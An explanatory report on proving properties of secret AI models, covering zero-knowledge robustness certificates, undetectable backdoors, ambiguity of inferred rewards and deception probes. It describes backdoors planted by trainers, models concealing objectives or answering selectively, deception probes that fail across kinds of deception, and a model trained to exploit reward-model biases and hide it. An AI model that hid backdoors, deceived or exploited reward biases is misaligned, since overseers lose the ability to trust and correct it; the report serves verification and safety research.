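In a deeper network, CROWN bounds one layer at a time and traces each neuron's bound back to the input. For m layers of n neurons each, the running time is proportional to m²n³, so doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. If a method instead splits every ReLU into cases, its running time may double with each extra neuron.

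### Checking the lines without revealing them

PANDA, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, proves in zero knowledge that a CROWN calculation is correct. The verifier knows the chosen input, ε, the network's layout, the claim and the commitment to the weights. The weights are secret, and so is every intermediate number in the calculation, because those numbers would reveal a lot about the weights. In the example, anyone who learned that the first neuron's range is −1 to 3 could work out that its weight is 2 or −2.

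The prover runs CROWN as usual, commits to all the resulting numbers, and proves that they are consistent with each other. For the first ReLU, it shows that the upper line equals ReLU at −1 and 3. This is enough because ReLU bends only upwards, so a line that meets it at both ends of an interval can't fall below it in between. For the lower line, the prover shows that the line passes through zero and that its slope a satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, so a is 0 or 1.

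Curved activation functions are harder to bound. For example, tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. On the interval from −1 to 2, the line 0.5z + 0.265 is above the curve at −1, 0, 1 and 2. But at z ≈ 0.88 the line is at 0.7057 and the curve is at 0.7071, so the line isn't a valid upper bound. Checking more points wouldn't rule out the line falling below the curve between them.

Zhong and colleagues solve this with calculus. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or at a point where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, so four checks, two at the ends and two at those points, cover the whole interval. Here the slopes match at about −0.88 and 0.88, and the check at 0.88 shows that the line is bad.

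A matching point that lies outside the interval doesn't matter, but telling the verifier which points lie outside would leak information about the weights. For an upper line, the prover therefore shows that the product

(u − z₂) × (h(z₂) − σ(z₂))

is not negative. Here u is the right end of the interval, z₂ is the right-hand matching point, h is the line and σ is the curve. If z₂ lies inside the interval, the first factor is positive, so the line must be at or above the curve. If z₂ lies beyond u, the first factor is negative, and the lines that CROWN chooses never make the second one positive. The verifier runs the same check in both cases and can't tell them apart.

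### What PANDA achieved

Zhong and colleagues started with up to 100 claims per network and ran PANDA on those that CROWN could certify, using one processor core per network.

| Network | Claims certified | Proving | Verifying | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ReLU, 2.9 million weights | 100 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| Handwritten digits, tanh, 2.9 million weights | 99 | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |
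| Risk level of medical queries, ReLU | 54 | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 0.00013 s |
| Text by a human or a robot, ReLU | 3 | 20 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 0.00014 s |
| Safe actions for a lunar lander, ReLU | 18 | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB | 0.00008 s |

On networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, proving takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN. The ratio is far higher for the small networks, but only because CROWN finishes almost instantly on them, while the cryptography takes a minimum amount of time regardless of network size.

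The proving times are impressive, but the number of certified claims matters at least as much. For the network that distinguishes human text from robot text, CROWN certified only 3 claims. The others may be false, or they may be true but CROWN can't prove them.

The tested code also isn't zero-knowledge. It uses simpler versions of the cryptographic protocols, and Zhong and colleagues warn against using it to protect a confidential model. They estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would increase proving time by a small constant factor.

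Rounding leaves a more serious gap. CROWN's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, whereas PANDA proves that a quantized version of the calculation passes its checks. Nobody has proved that passing those checks guarantees that even the quantized network is robust. The evidence for this is empirical. On the digit networks, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 1% with ReLU and by up to 6.3% with tanh, and PANDA confirmed every claim CROWN had certified.

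That is reassuring about honest provers, but a dishonest one could look for a network where rounding errors do the most damage. Zamir (2026), in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, shows that for any network, another network computes the same function but lets an adversary steer its output using errors no larger than ordinary approximation errors in each layer. This counterexample concerns proofs of inference that tolerate some error in each layer. PANDA's prover has less freedom because it must prove that it rounded every number correctly, but it still chooses the weights.

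### Other systems

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had already certified a related property, individual fairness, in *FairProof* (2024). Suppose a bank's model predicts that a customer will default on a loan. The bank gives the customer a distance ε and a proof that the prediction would be the same for anyone of either gender whose other details were within ε of the customer's. To compute ε, the bank sets gender to each possible value in turn, finds how far the other details can move before the prediction changes, and reports the smallest distance.

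FairProof finds these distances with a geometric search. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function. The search starts in the customer's region and crosses the nearest borders first until it reaches one where the prediction changes. To keep the proof simple, FairProof measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each border rather than to the border itself. The reported ε may therefore be smaller than the true value, but never larger.

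The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and FairProof has to prepare for all of them in advance. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with no more than ten hidden neurons, and on one credit dataset a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average. Each proof also reveals how many borders the search crossed. Zhong and colleagues put FairProof's limit at about 100 weights. When they tried it on their smallest digit network, four of five attempts ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes. (They had to rewrite its preparation phase, whose code was never public.)

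But FairProof gives each customer a certificate for their own case, so the bank can't present certificates for only a few favourable inputs. Luck and colleagues note that this also protects FairProof from the attacks on public test sets described earlier, although it gives no assurance before the model is in use.

Another 2026 system, Azkaban, addresses the rounding problem. According to Zhong and colleagues, it proves a different bounding method in zero knowledge and tracks rounding errors with intervals, so its bounds provably hold after quantization. They say PANDA proves faster and produces much smaller proofs. This comparison comes from a competitor, but the trade-off is plausible, and for a safety certificate the provable bound seems worth a good deal of extra proving time.

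Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, use secure two-party computation instead of a zero-knowledge proof. The model's owner and the customer run CROWN together, which keeps both the weights and the customer's input private. However, their security argument assumes that the owner follows the protocol, and a suspicious customer can't assume that. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, a thesis, avoids exact verification by running the network on randomly generated inputs inside the proof. This takes less computation, but the result is a statistical claim based on a sample, so it doesn't cover every input.

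### How far a local certificate reaches

A robustness certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a hospital's model wrongly rates a dying patient as low risk, the hospital could still prove that the rating stays the same under every small change to the reported symptoms.

The certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and larger neighbourhoods quickly become harder to certify. In the two-neuron network, m never exceeds −2.17 for any x, so the label never changes. But widening the interval from [0, 2] to [−1, 3] raises CROWN's upper bound on m from −0.5 to 2.5, and the proof fails.

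Cutting the wider interval at 0.5 makes the proof work, because CROWN then computes bounds of −2.5 and −2 on the two pieces. A few cuts are enough for a network with one input, but halving the range of each of 784 pixels produces 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, about 10²³⁶. Better methods choose where to cut, but nobody can cover the space of all images with small certified neighbourhoods, let alone the space of all prompts.

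For text, someone also has to decide which inputs count as close. A developer might certify that typos and synonyms don't change how a classifier labels a medical query, which would be useful to a hospital. A similar certificate for a chatbot would cover slight rewordings of one prompt. The claim "This model never acts against its users" covers all prompts and long sequences of actions, so even a large collection of local certificates would fall far short of proving it.

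### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Another approach uses knowledge of how the network works to cover all inputs at once. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a network's outputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) turns explanations from this field into formal guarantees about accuracy.

The test case was a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with one attention layer and nothing else. It was trained to return the largest of K numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, trying every input takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. But if the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof can check those two steps instead. Comparing how strongly the network attends to each possible pair of numbers takes only 64²,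 or 4,096, comparisons. The proof must then bound the effect of everything in the network that this two-step explanation leaves out.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a researcher writes a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case lower bound on accuracy. A poor explanation only weakens the bound, so nobody has to trust the explanation. The network's owner could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the program returned, say, 95%, while keeping both the weights and the explanation secret.

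In the experiments, more understanding led to shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* couldn't significantly shorten the part of the proof about how the network copies a number to its output. It also identifies a problem likely to get worse in larger networks. Every part of the weights that the explanation doesn't account for adds some error. Because this error has no known structure, the proof must assume the worst case each time, and these worst cases compound through the calculation. One suggested remedy is to argue about typical errors instead, but that would replace the guarantee with a heuristic estimate.

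Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this line of work, but the original network lacked the multilayer blocks and normalisation steps that standard language models contain, and its task had an exact right answer. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so a proven 99% on 17 million inputs allows about 170,000 wrong answers, any one of which could be the response to a hidden trigger.

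### Backdoors that no audit can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it change a model's output by altering the input in a particular way. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected in a feasible amount of time. The exact result depends on how much the auditor can see.

If the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, a malicious trainer can put an undetectable backdoor in any model. The auditor can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The proof of this result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most internet security.

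If the auditor can also read the architecture, the weights and the training data, the theorem covers a narrower class of models, those trained by certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. It also relies on a stronger but still standard cryptographic assumption. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and plants the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. No feasible test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

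The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. That conclusion is too broad for auditors who can read the weights, because the theorem doesn't show that every network can hide a backdoor from them. But the theorem does mean that no general audit method is guaranteed to find one. A perfect score on 10,000 fresh tests would not rule out such a backdoor. Neither would a proof of training if the trainer could choose the seed, because every training step would be genuine.

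The theorem also limits certificates. The backdoor works by changing an input slightly to change its label, which a robustness certificate rules out. Where CROWN succeeds and its arithmetic is sound, no trigger exists in the certified neighbourhood, whoever trained the model. But any efficient method that certifies models from their weights alone must almost always fail on honest models of the class in the theorem. It must fail on the backdoored models, because the claim is false for them, so if it certified most honest ones it would tell the two apart, which the theorem proves impossible.

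An honest owner can get around this by proving something about the model's history that the weights don't show. For example, the trainer could take its random seed from a public lottery, as described earlier, and prove the complete training run. Whether this rules out a backdoor depends on how the backdoor was inserted.

| Source of the backdoor | Excluded by a public seed and a complete proof of training? |
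|---|---|
| Specially chosen "random" numbers | Yes |
| Changes to the weights after training | Yes |
| Starting weights from a backdoored model | Yes, if the starting weights also come from the seed |
| Harmful examples in the approved data | No |
| A mechanism hidden in the approved code or network layout | No |

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the right answer for every input x is 3x, with arithmetic done on remainders after division by 101, as in the small field used earlier. A model answers correctly except at x = 17, where a backdoor makes it return 0. The user knows the right answer is some fixed multiple of x, but doesn't know the multiple or the trigger. To get the answer for 17, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the model about 17 + 40 = 57 and about 40. The model returns 70 and 19, and the difference is 51, which is 3 × 17.

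This fails only if one of the two random-looking questions is the trigger, which has a 2 in 101 chance of happening. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes failure much less likely. But the method works only if the user already knows a rule that connects the right answers to one another, and nobody knows such a rule for the right answers to questions people ask a chatbot.

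## If a model's behaviour were certified, would its objectives follow?

Suppose a developer could prove exactly what its secret model does in every situation the model might meet, which no existing certificate comes close to doing. The proof would establish the model's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation, but a verifier would still have to infer the model's objective from that policy. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. They represent an objective as a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes, and look for the reward function that the agent is maximising.

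### Many rewards fit the same policy

Suppose an agent in state A can stay there or move permanently to state B. The reward is 1 for each step it stays in A, 0 for the step on which it moves, and 2 for each step it stays in B. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so staying in A forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Staying in B forever is worth twice that, or 20. Moving there takes one step, so it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the agent moves.

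The rewards can change a great deal without affecting this decision. For example, A could have a potential of 0 and B a potential of 10. Each step's new reward would be its old reward plus 0.9 times the potential of the state where the step ends, minus the potential of the state where it begins.

| Step | Original reward | Change | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
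| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 1 |

Staying in B forever is now worth only 10, so moving is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. Staying in A is still worth 10. The agent makes the same choice by the same margin, but its objective looks quite different. Under the original rewards, it moved because B gave a higher reward than A, but now the two give the same reward and it moves because the move itself earns a reward of 9.

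This technique, potential shaping, never changes which policies are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that it also can't be detected by watching an agent that makes mistakes, but fewer of them when more is at stake. Such an agent's mistakes could reveal how much more it values one option than another, but shaping leaves those differences unchanged.

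Shaping is only one source of ambiguity. If the reward is x for staying in A, y for moving and z for staying in B, then moving is optimal whenever y + 9z ≥ 10x. Both reward functions in the table satisfy this. So does a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy equally good. Another solution is x = 1, y = 200, z = −10, which penalises the agent for every step it stays in B but rewards the move enough to make it worthwhile.

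*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and identified the set's size as a key problem. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This gives an engineer a usable reward, but it isn't evidence that the agent has that reward rather than another in the set.

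### Agents that plan badly

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at achieving its objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

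Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner (a mapping from rewards to policies). This is trivial to prove, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. For example, an agent that moves from A to B might want to stay in A but be hopeless at planning.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out contrived ones. A planner that always picks the best action for some reward behaves identically to one that always picks the worst action for the opposite reward, and describing the second takes only a few extra symbols. One of the simplest explanations is that the agent has no objective and just follows its policy. Their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions, but they argue that the result holds for any reasonable language.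 They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would consider sensible is usually more complicated than these.

That work is about human preferences, and we have some extra information about a trained model. Training favours policies that earn reward, so a planner that reliably picks the worst action is implausible. But this evidence comes from knowing how the model was made, not from its certified behaviour, and it is weaker for situations unlike those in training, as the CoinRun agent showed. A certificate of a model's behaviour can't settle a dispute between a critic who calls the model hostile and competent and a developer who calls it friendly and clumsy.

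### Situations outside the certificate

Ambiguity about an agent's reward function is harmless if every candidate function predicts the same actions in every situation the agent will encounter. Real certificates cover only a small part of those situations, such as the inputs close to one example or a sample of conversations.

Suppose the certificate covers only A and B, and the agent enters a third state, C, only if something outside its control puts it there. In C it can copy a file or delete it, and either action returns it to A. One candidate reward function gives 5 for copying and 0 for deleting, and another swaps these values. Both match the original rewards in A and B, so the agent behaves the same there under either, and no amount of certified behaviour can show which one it has.

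Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal agent's behaviour puts almost no constraint on its rewards in states it never visits. It does constrain the value of the steps that lead to those states. If B had a door to C and the agent never used it, we would know that going through the door was worth no more than staying in B, which is worth 20. But C could still be worth 1,000 to the agent if going through the door carried a penalty of 900. Such an agent would stay out of C until the penalty fell.

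The inferred reward can also fail when the states stay the same but the odds of each outcome change. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. A reward of 10 for the first outcome and 0 for the second averages 5, and so does the reverse. If the first outcome becomes nine times as likely as the second, the averages are 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues show that, when rewards depend on a step's outcome as well as on the action, for many kinds of data about an agent the inferred reward could be anything wherever the odds have changed. A model with frozen weights would still respond to each input as certified, but the inferred reward would not reliably predict what a retrained version would do in the new conditions.

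### What varied environments reveal

Deliberately changing the agent's circumstances can help identify its rewards, because rewards that produce the same behaviour in one setting may produce different behaviour in another. Suppose the agent in the original example discounts by 0.4 instead of 0.9. With the original rewards, staying in A is worth about 1.67 and moving about 1.33, so it stays, but with the reshaped rewards, moving is worth about 9.67, so it moves. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two different discount factors, or sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity for a standard model of agents that choose somewhat randomly.

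Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many environments an experimenter needs to identify an agent's rewards. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might get a reward only from x, or it might also get a smaller one from a square y. The experimenter can tell which is true by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, then it must get some reward from y.

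With complete control over the environment, their method works as follows:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent choose between the two states in each pair. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is the agent's favourite.
2. Find its least favourite state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

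If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70% chance of its favourite state and a 30% chance of its least favourite, the state's reward is 0.7 on a scale where the least favourite is 0 and the favourite is 1. The experimenter can test many states at once, so 1,000 states require only about 27 environments for an accuracy of 0.01. The rewards found this way are unique apart from the choice of scale, which doesn't affect behaviour. An agent with the same reward everywhere is an exception, because it may do anything. By contrast, in experiments with 10-by-10 mazes, where rewards ranged from 0 to 10, the best of many attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze had an error of more than 5.

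This result assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments don't necessarily help if the agent's planner is unknown. The experimenter must also be able to rearrange the world at will, which is possible for an agent in a maze but not for a language model deployed in a company. A prompt can describe a rearranged world, but as noted earlier, that tests only how the model responds to descriptions.

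Competence across many goals does reveal what a model knows about its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent receives goals as instructions and can carry out goals with many steps, an observer can reconstruct the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

For example, suppose a switch works on some unknown fraction p of presses. Ask the agent to press it 100 times and bring about one of two results, either at most k successes or more than k. A competent agent will pursue the likelier result. If its choice changes when k is around 30, then p is about 0.3. In general, the error is at most

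√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can manage in sequence and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error for p = 0.3 is at most about 0.065. The result breaks down for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, whose behaviour need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything around them.

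The method needs only the agent's policy, so it would work on a model with secret weights. But it assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues describe the environment, the goal and the policy as three things, any two of which can help determine the third. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and the environment, while their method starts with the policy and the goal to infer the environment. Neither can recover both the goal and the environment from behaviour alone. A model that follows every instruction competently may have no other goal, or it may have one that doesn't conflict with any of those instructions.

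### Can certified limits replace knowledge of goals?

Perhaps a verifier doesn't need to know the objective. A company deciding whether to let a rival's AI system operate near its network, for example, needs to know what the system will do. If a proof shows that the system will never connect to the network, the company has no reason to care about the system's objectives for the network.

This argument holds for the inputs the certificate covers. If the certificate covers every input, knowing the system's goals would add nothing to predictions of its actions. But knowledge of goals is most useful in cases nobody has examined, and certified behaviour does not determine the goals in those cases. Certified limits can therefore replace knowledge of goals only if they cover every case that matters.

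Code can impose some limits. For example, an agent whose code gives it no way to make payments can't make one itself, but it could still persuade a person to make one. To rule that out, a proof has to cover the effects of the system's output on the world.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for such proofs. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
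- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the AI system, so it would hold even if nobody knew what the system was pursuing. As with other certificates, a developer could in principle prove the guarantee in zero knowledge. But the world model and the specification would probably have to be public, because a rival has little reason to accept a guarantee based on assumptions it can't inspect.

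Whoever writes the specification still has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for narrow systems, such as a robot that must avoid collisions. Their example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Alternatively, the specification could forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful. That requires less knowledge of the world, but someone would have to extract the chatbot's beliefs, and the claim would then be about the model's internals rather than its behaviour.

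People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This avoids having to predict people exactly, but the guarantee depends on the list. If the list includes people following any instruction they receive, it will be very hard to prove that a system that sends messages is safe. If the list leaves this out, the guarantee may not cover manipulation.

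### Is the world too complicated?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees about the real world are out of reach. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about proposals that require a model of human biology, comparing this requirement to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The talk supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

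Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex and give three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for 1,000 steps will stay safe with a probability of at least 90%. This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, but the guarantee soon weakens, falling to about 37% for 10,000 steps.

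They also argue that an AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to be dangerous, so if dangerous systems are possible, accurate world models must be too. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports this by showing that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains such a model. However, an attacker needs to understand the world only well enough for one plan to work, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan. The recovered model is also least reliable about rare events, which include many of the disasters that a guarantee should prevent. For an event that happens once in 1,000 attempts, the same formula with n = 101 and a perfect agent allows an error more than four times the event's probability.

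Their final reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and a rival could examine the assumptions and reject any it doubted, but the reply doesn't show that the assumptions will be good enough.

The disagreement is partly about which systems people have in mind. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without modelling every atom in a bridge, so a useful guarantee doesn't always require complete rules for physics. But a bridge has a narrow purpose, and engineers can measure the loads it must carry. The same approach could work for an AI system that controls a power station's valves. Dickson's objection is much stronger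 for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, which is also the kind of system whose goals people worry about most.

### Proofs attached to single answers

A less ambitious approach is to certify each answer rather than the system that produces it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit et al., 2024) proposes training models to prove their own answers correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes these "self-proving" models as demonstrating the correctness of their outputs to a fixed verifier.

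For example, suppose someone asks a model for the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462, and it answers 21. It can prove this by also giving the numbers −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers in the question and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 21. The verifier doesn't need to find the answer or know anything about the model.

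A proof of correctness shows that an answer is right regardless of which model produced it, whereas a proof of inference shows only which model produced it. Proofs of correctness are the best case for relying on certified limits instead of knowledge of a model's goals. A hostile model can't get a wrong answer accepted any more than a friendly one can, and the user doesn't need a commitment to the weights.

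But someone has to define a correct answer precisely and write a verifier that recognises one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* points out that self-proving models rely on hand-designed verifiers, and explores training the verifier instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier who may make mistakes. It distinguishes guarantees that limit how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, whatever the prover does, from guarantees about the average error over a set of tasks. The difference matters if a model has goals of its own, because a person who accepts only 1% of wrong answers on average might accept nearly all of those the model designed to exploit the person's blind spots.

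Even a perfect verifier enforces only the definition of correctness it was given. If that definition mentions only sorting, a program that sorts a list correctly and also sends a copy to a stranger will pass. A model could also answer selectively, solving every problem except those whose solutions would help its developer's rivals, and every proof it gave would still be valid.

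## Can a proof about a model's internal activity reveal its objectives?

Two models can behave identically but compute their answers differently, so a certificate of behaviour leaves out some of the evidence a model's owner has. At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. If objectives are represented inside the network, as one of the four accounts holds, a harmful objective might leave a recognisable pattern in these numbers. The developer could then prove something about that pattern.

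The usual tool for finding such patterns is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Researchers choose the coefficients so that the total is high on, say, deceptive answers and low on honest ones. This is ordinary arithmetic, so a zero-knowledge proof can cover it:

> The prover knows weights that match the commitment c. When the network runs with those weights on each of the listed inputs, the public probe w, applied to layer k, gives a reading below the threshold t at every token.

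This statement covers only the listed inputs, unlike the compact proofs described earlier, which use an explanation of a network to bound its accuracy over all inputs.

### One extra sum per token

Suppose layer k produces the activation (2, −1, 3) at some token, the probe is (1, 4, 2) and the threshold is 5. The reading is 1 × 2 + 4 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 4, which passes. The prover has to show that the committed weights produce the hidden activation from the input, that applying the probe to that activation gives the hidden reading, and that the reading is below 5.

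The first step accounts for nearly all the computation. An activation in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, consists of 5,376 numbers (Kumar, 2026, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*). For each token, running the network therefore takes roughly 27 billion multiplications, and a probe adds 5,376 multiplications and one comparison.

Some proof systems already commit to the activations a probe reads. *zkLLMPoT* commits to every activation. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments to the activations between layers. A proof about a probe could use one of those commitments, and the layers after layer k would need a proof only if the claim also involved the model's output.

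If the proof shows only that the reading is below 5, the verifier learns very little about the activation. Publishing the readings would leak the activation, just as publishing outputs leaks weights, and readings from three suitable probes would reveal all three of its numbers. Yes-or-no answers can also gradually leak information about the activation if the verifier is allowed to keep changing the threshold.

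If a developer fits a probe to its own model, publishing the coefficients also discloses how the model separates honest text from deceptive text. The developer could instead commit to a secret probe and prove that it fitted the probe by a public procedure.

Nobody appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof that applies a deception or goal probe to a secret model. The nearest precedent is *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023), a system for ownership disputes. The owner of a network hides a 32-bit watermark in its activations. To show that someone else's network is a copy, the owner proves that the watermark reappears when that network's activations on secret inputs are averaged and multiplied by a secret matrix. This amounts to running 32 secret probes, but on a public network. Proving took 45 seconds for a small digit classifier and 11 seconds for another small image network.

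Sheybani and colleagues assume that the owner follows the protocol. Without that assumption, someone could choose a matrix that extracts a "watermark" from almost any network. A secret deception probe would have the same weakness unless the proof also covered how the developer obtained it. A related system, *ExpProof* (2025), proves that an explanation of a secret model's decision is the correct result of a standard explanation method.

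### What deception probes detect

Deception isn't an objective, but a model with a hidden harmful goal would probably have to deceive people at some point. Researchers usually score a deception probe by how often it gives a deceptive answer a higher reading than an honest one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Kumar reports that a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.999 in 2025 on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

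Kumar tested whether such results hold up across different kinds of deception. The experiments used four sizes of Gemma 3 and three datasets, which covered false answers to factual questions, role-played deception, and statements that contradict the model's apparent beliefs. These are the scores for the largest model:

| Probe trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
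|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was nearly perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on, but most did no better than guessing on the others. A score of 0.15 is much worse than guessing, because the probe gives the honest answer a higher deception reading than the deceptive answer 85% of the time. A certificate based on that probe would favour the more deceptive model.

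The high scores are also hard to interpret. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" factual examples, the model gave the right answer despite an instruction to lie. The probe flagged these examples just as well as the real lies, so it may have been detecting the instruction. A model that deceived people for reasons of its own would have no such instruction in its prompt.

Some of the failures can be fixed. For example, probes on the largest model did no better than chance when the model answered in the style of a pirate or a poet, but adding four styles to the training data raised the score to 0.983 on four other styles. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on true and false factual statements and tested them on ten datasets of richer deception. It concludes that probes detect intent rather than particular content, but it favours separate probes for particular kinds of deception. With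 separate probes, a regulator would have to list the kinds of deception it wanted to detect.

A good score doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists, either. Suppose the probe gives readings between 1 and 2 for honest answers in plain English and between 3 and 4 for deceptive ones, but in legal English the ranges are 4 to 5 and 6 to 7. The probe separates honest from deceptive answers perfectly within each style, but no single threshold works for both.

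A more basic difficulty is deciding which examples are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise be responding by reflex, without trying to influence what Alice believes, and a model told to play a liar may only be following instructions.

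To label an example as strategic, researchers must already know something about the model's beliefs and goals, which the probe was supposed to reveal. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances and seeing how the model responds. For instance, a poker player who is bluffing would act differently if they thought their opponent would see through it. So validating the probe requires the kind of behavioural experiment it was meant to replace.

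### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model to have a known objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the reward models used in its training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it.

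In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for the same objective with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens measures how a small change in an activation affects the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging this effect over 1,000 texts gives each word a set of coefficients that work like a linear probe.

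The researchers applied the lens at the start of the model's response to ordinary prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words, but never did so in a comparison model without the planted objective.

A developer could turn this result into a predicate fairly easily. To prove that "reward" is outside the top 25 at some layer, the developer only has to show that 25 other words have higher readings, which takes 26 sums. The coefficients depend on the secret weights, so the developer would also have to prove that it computed them correctly, but only once per model.

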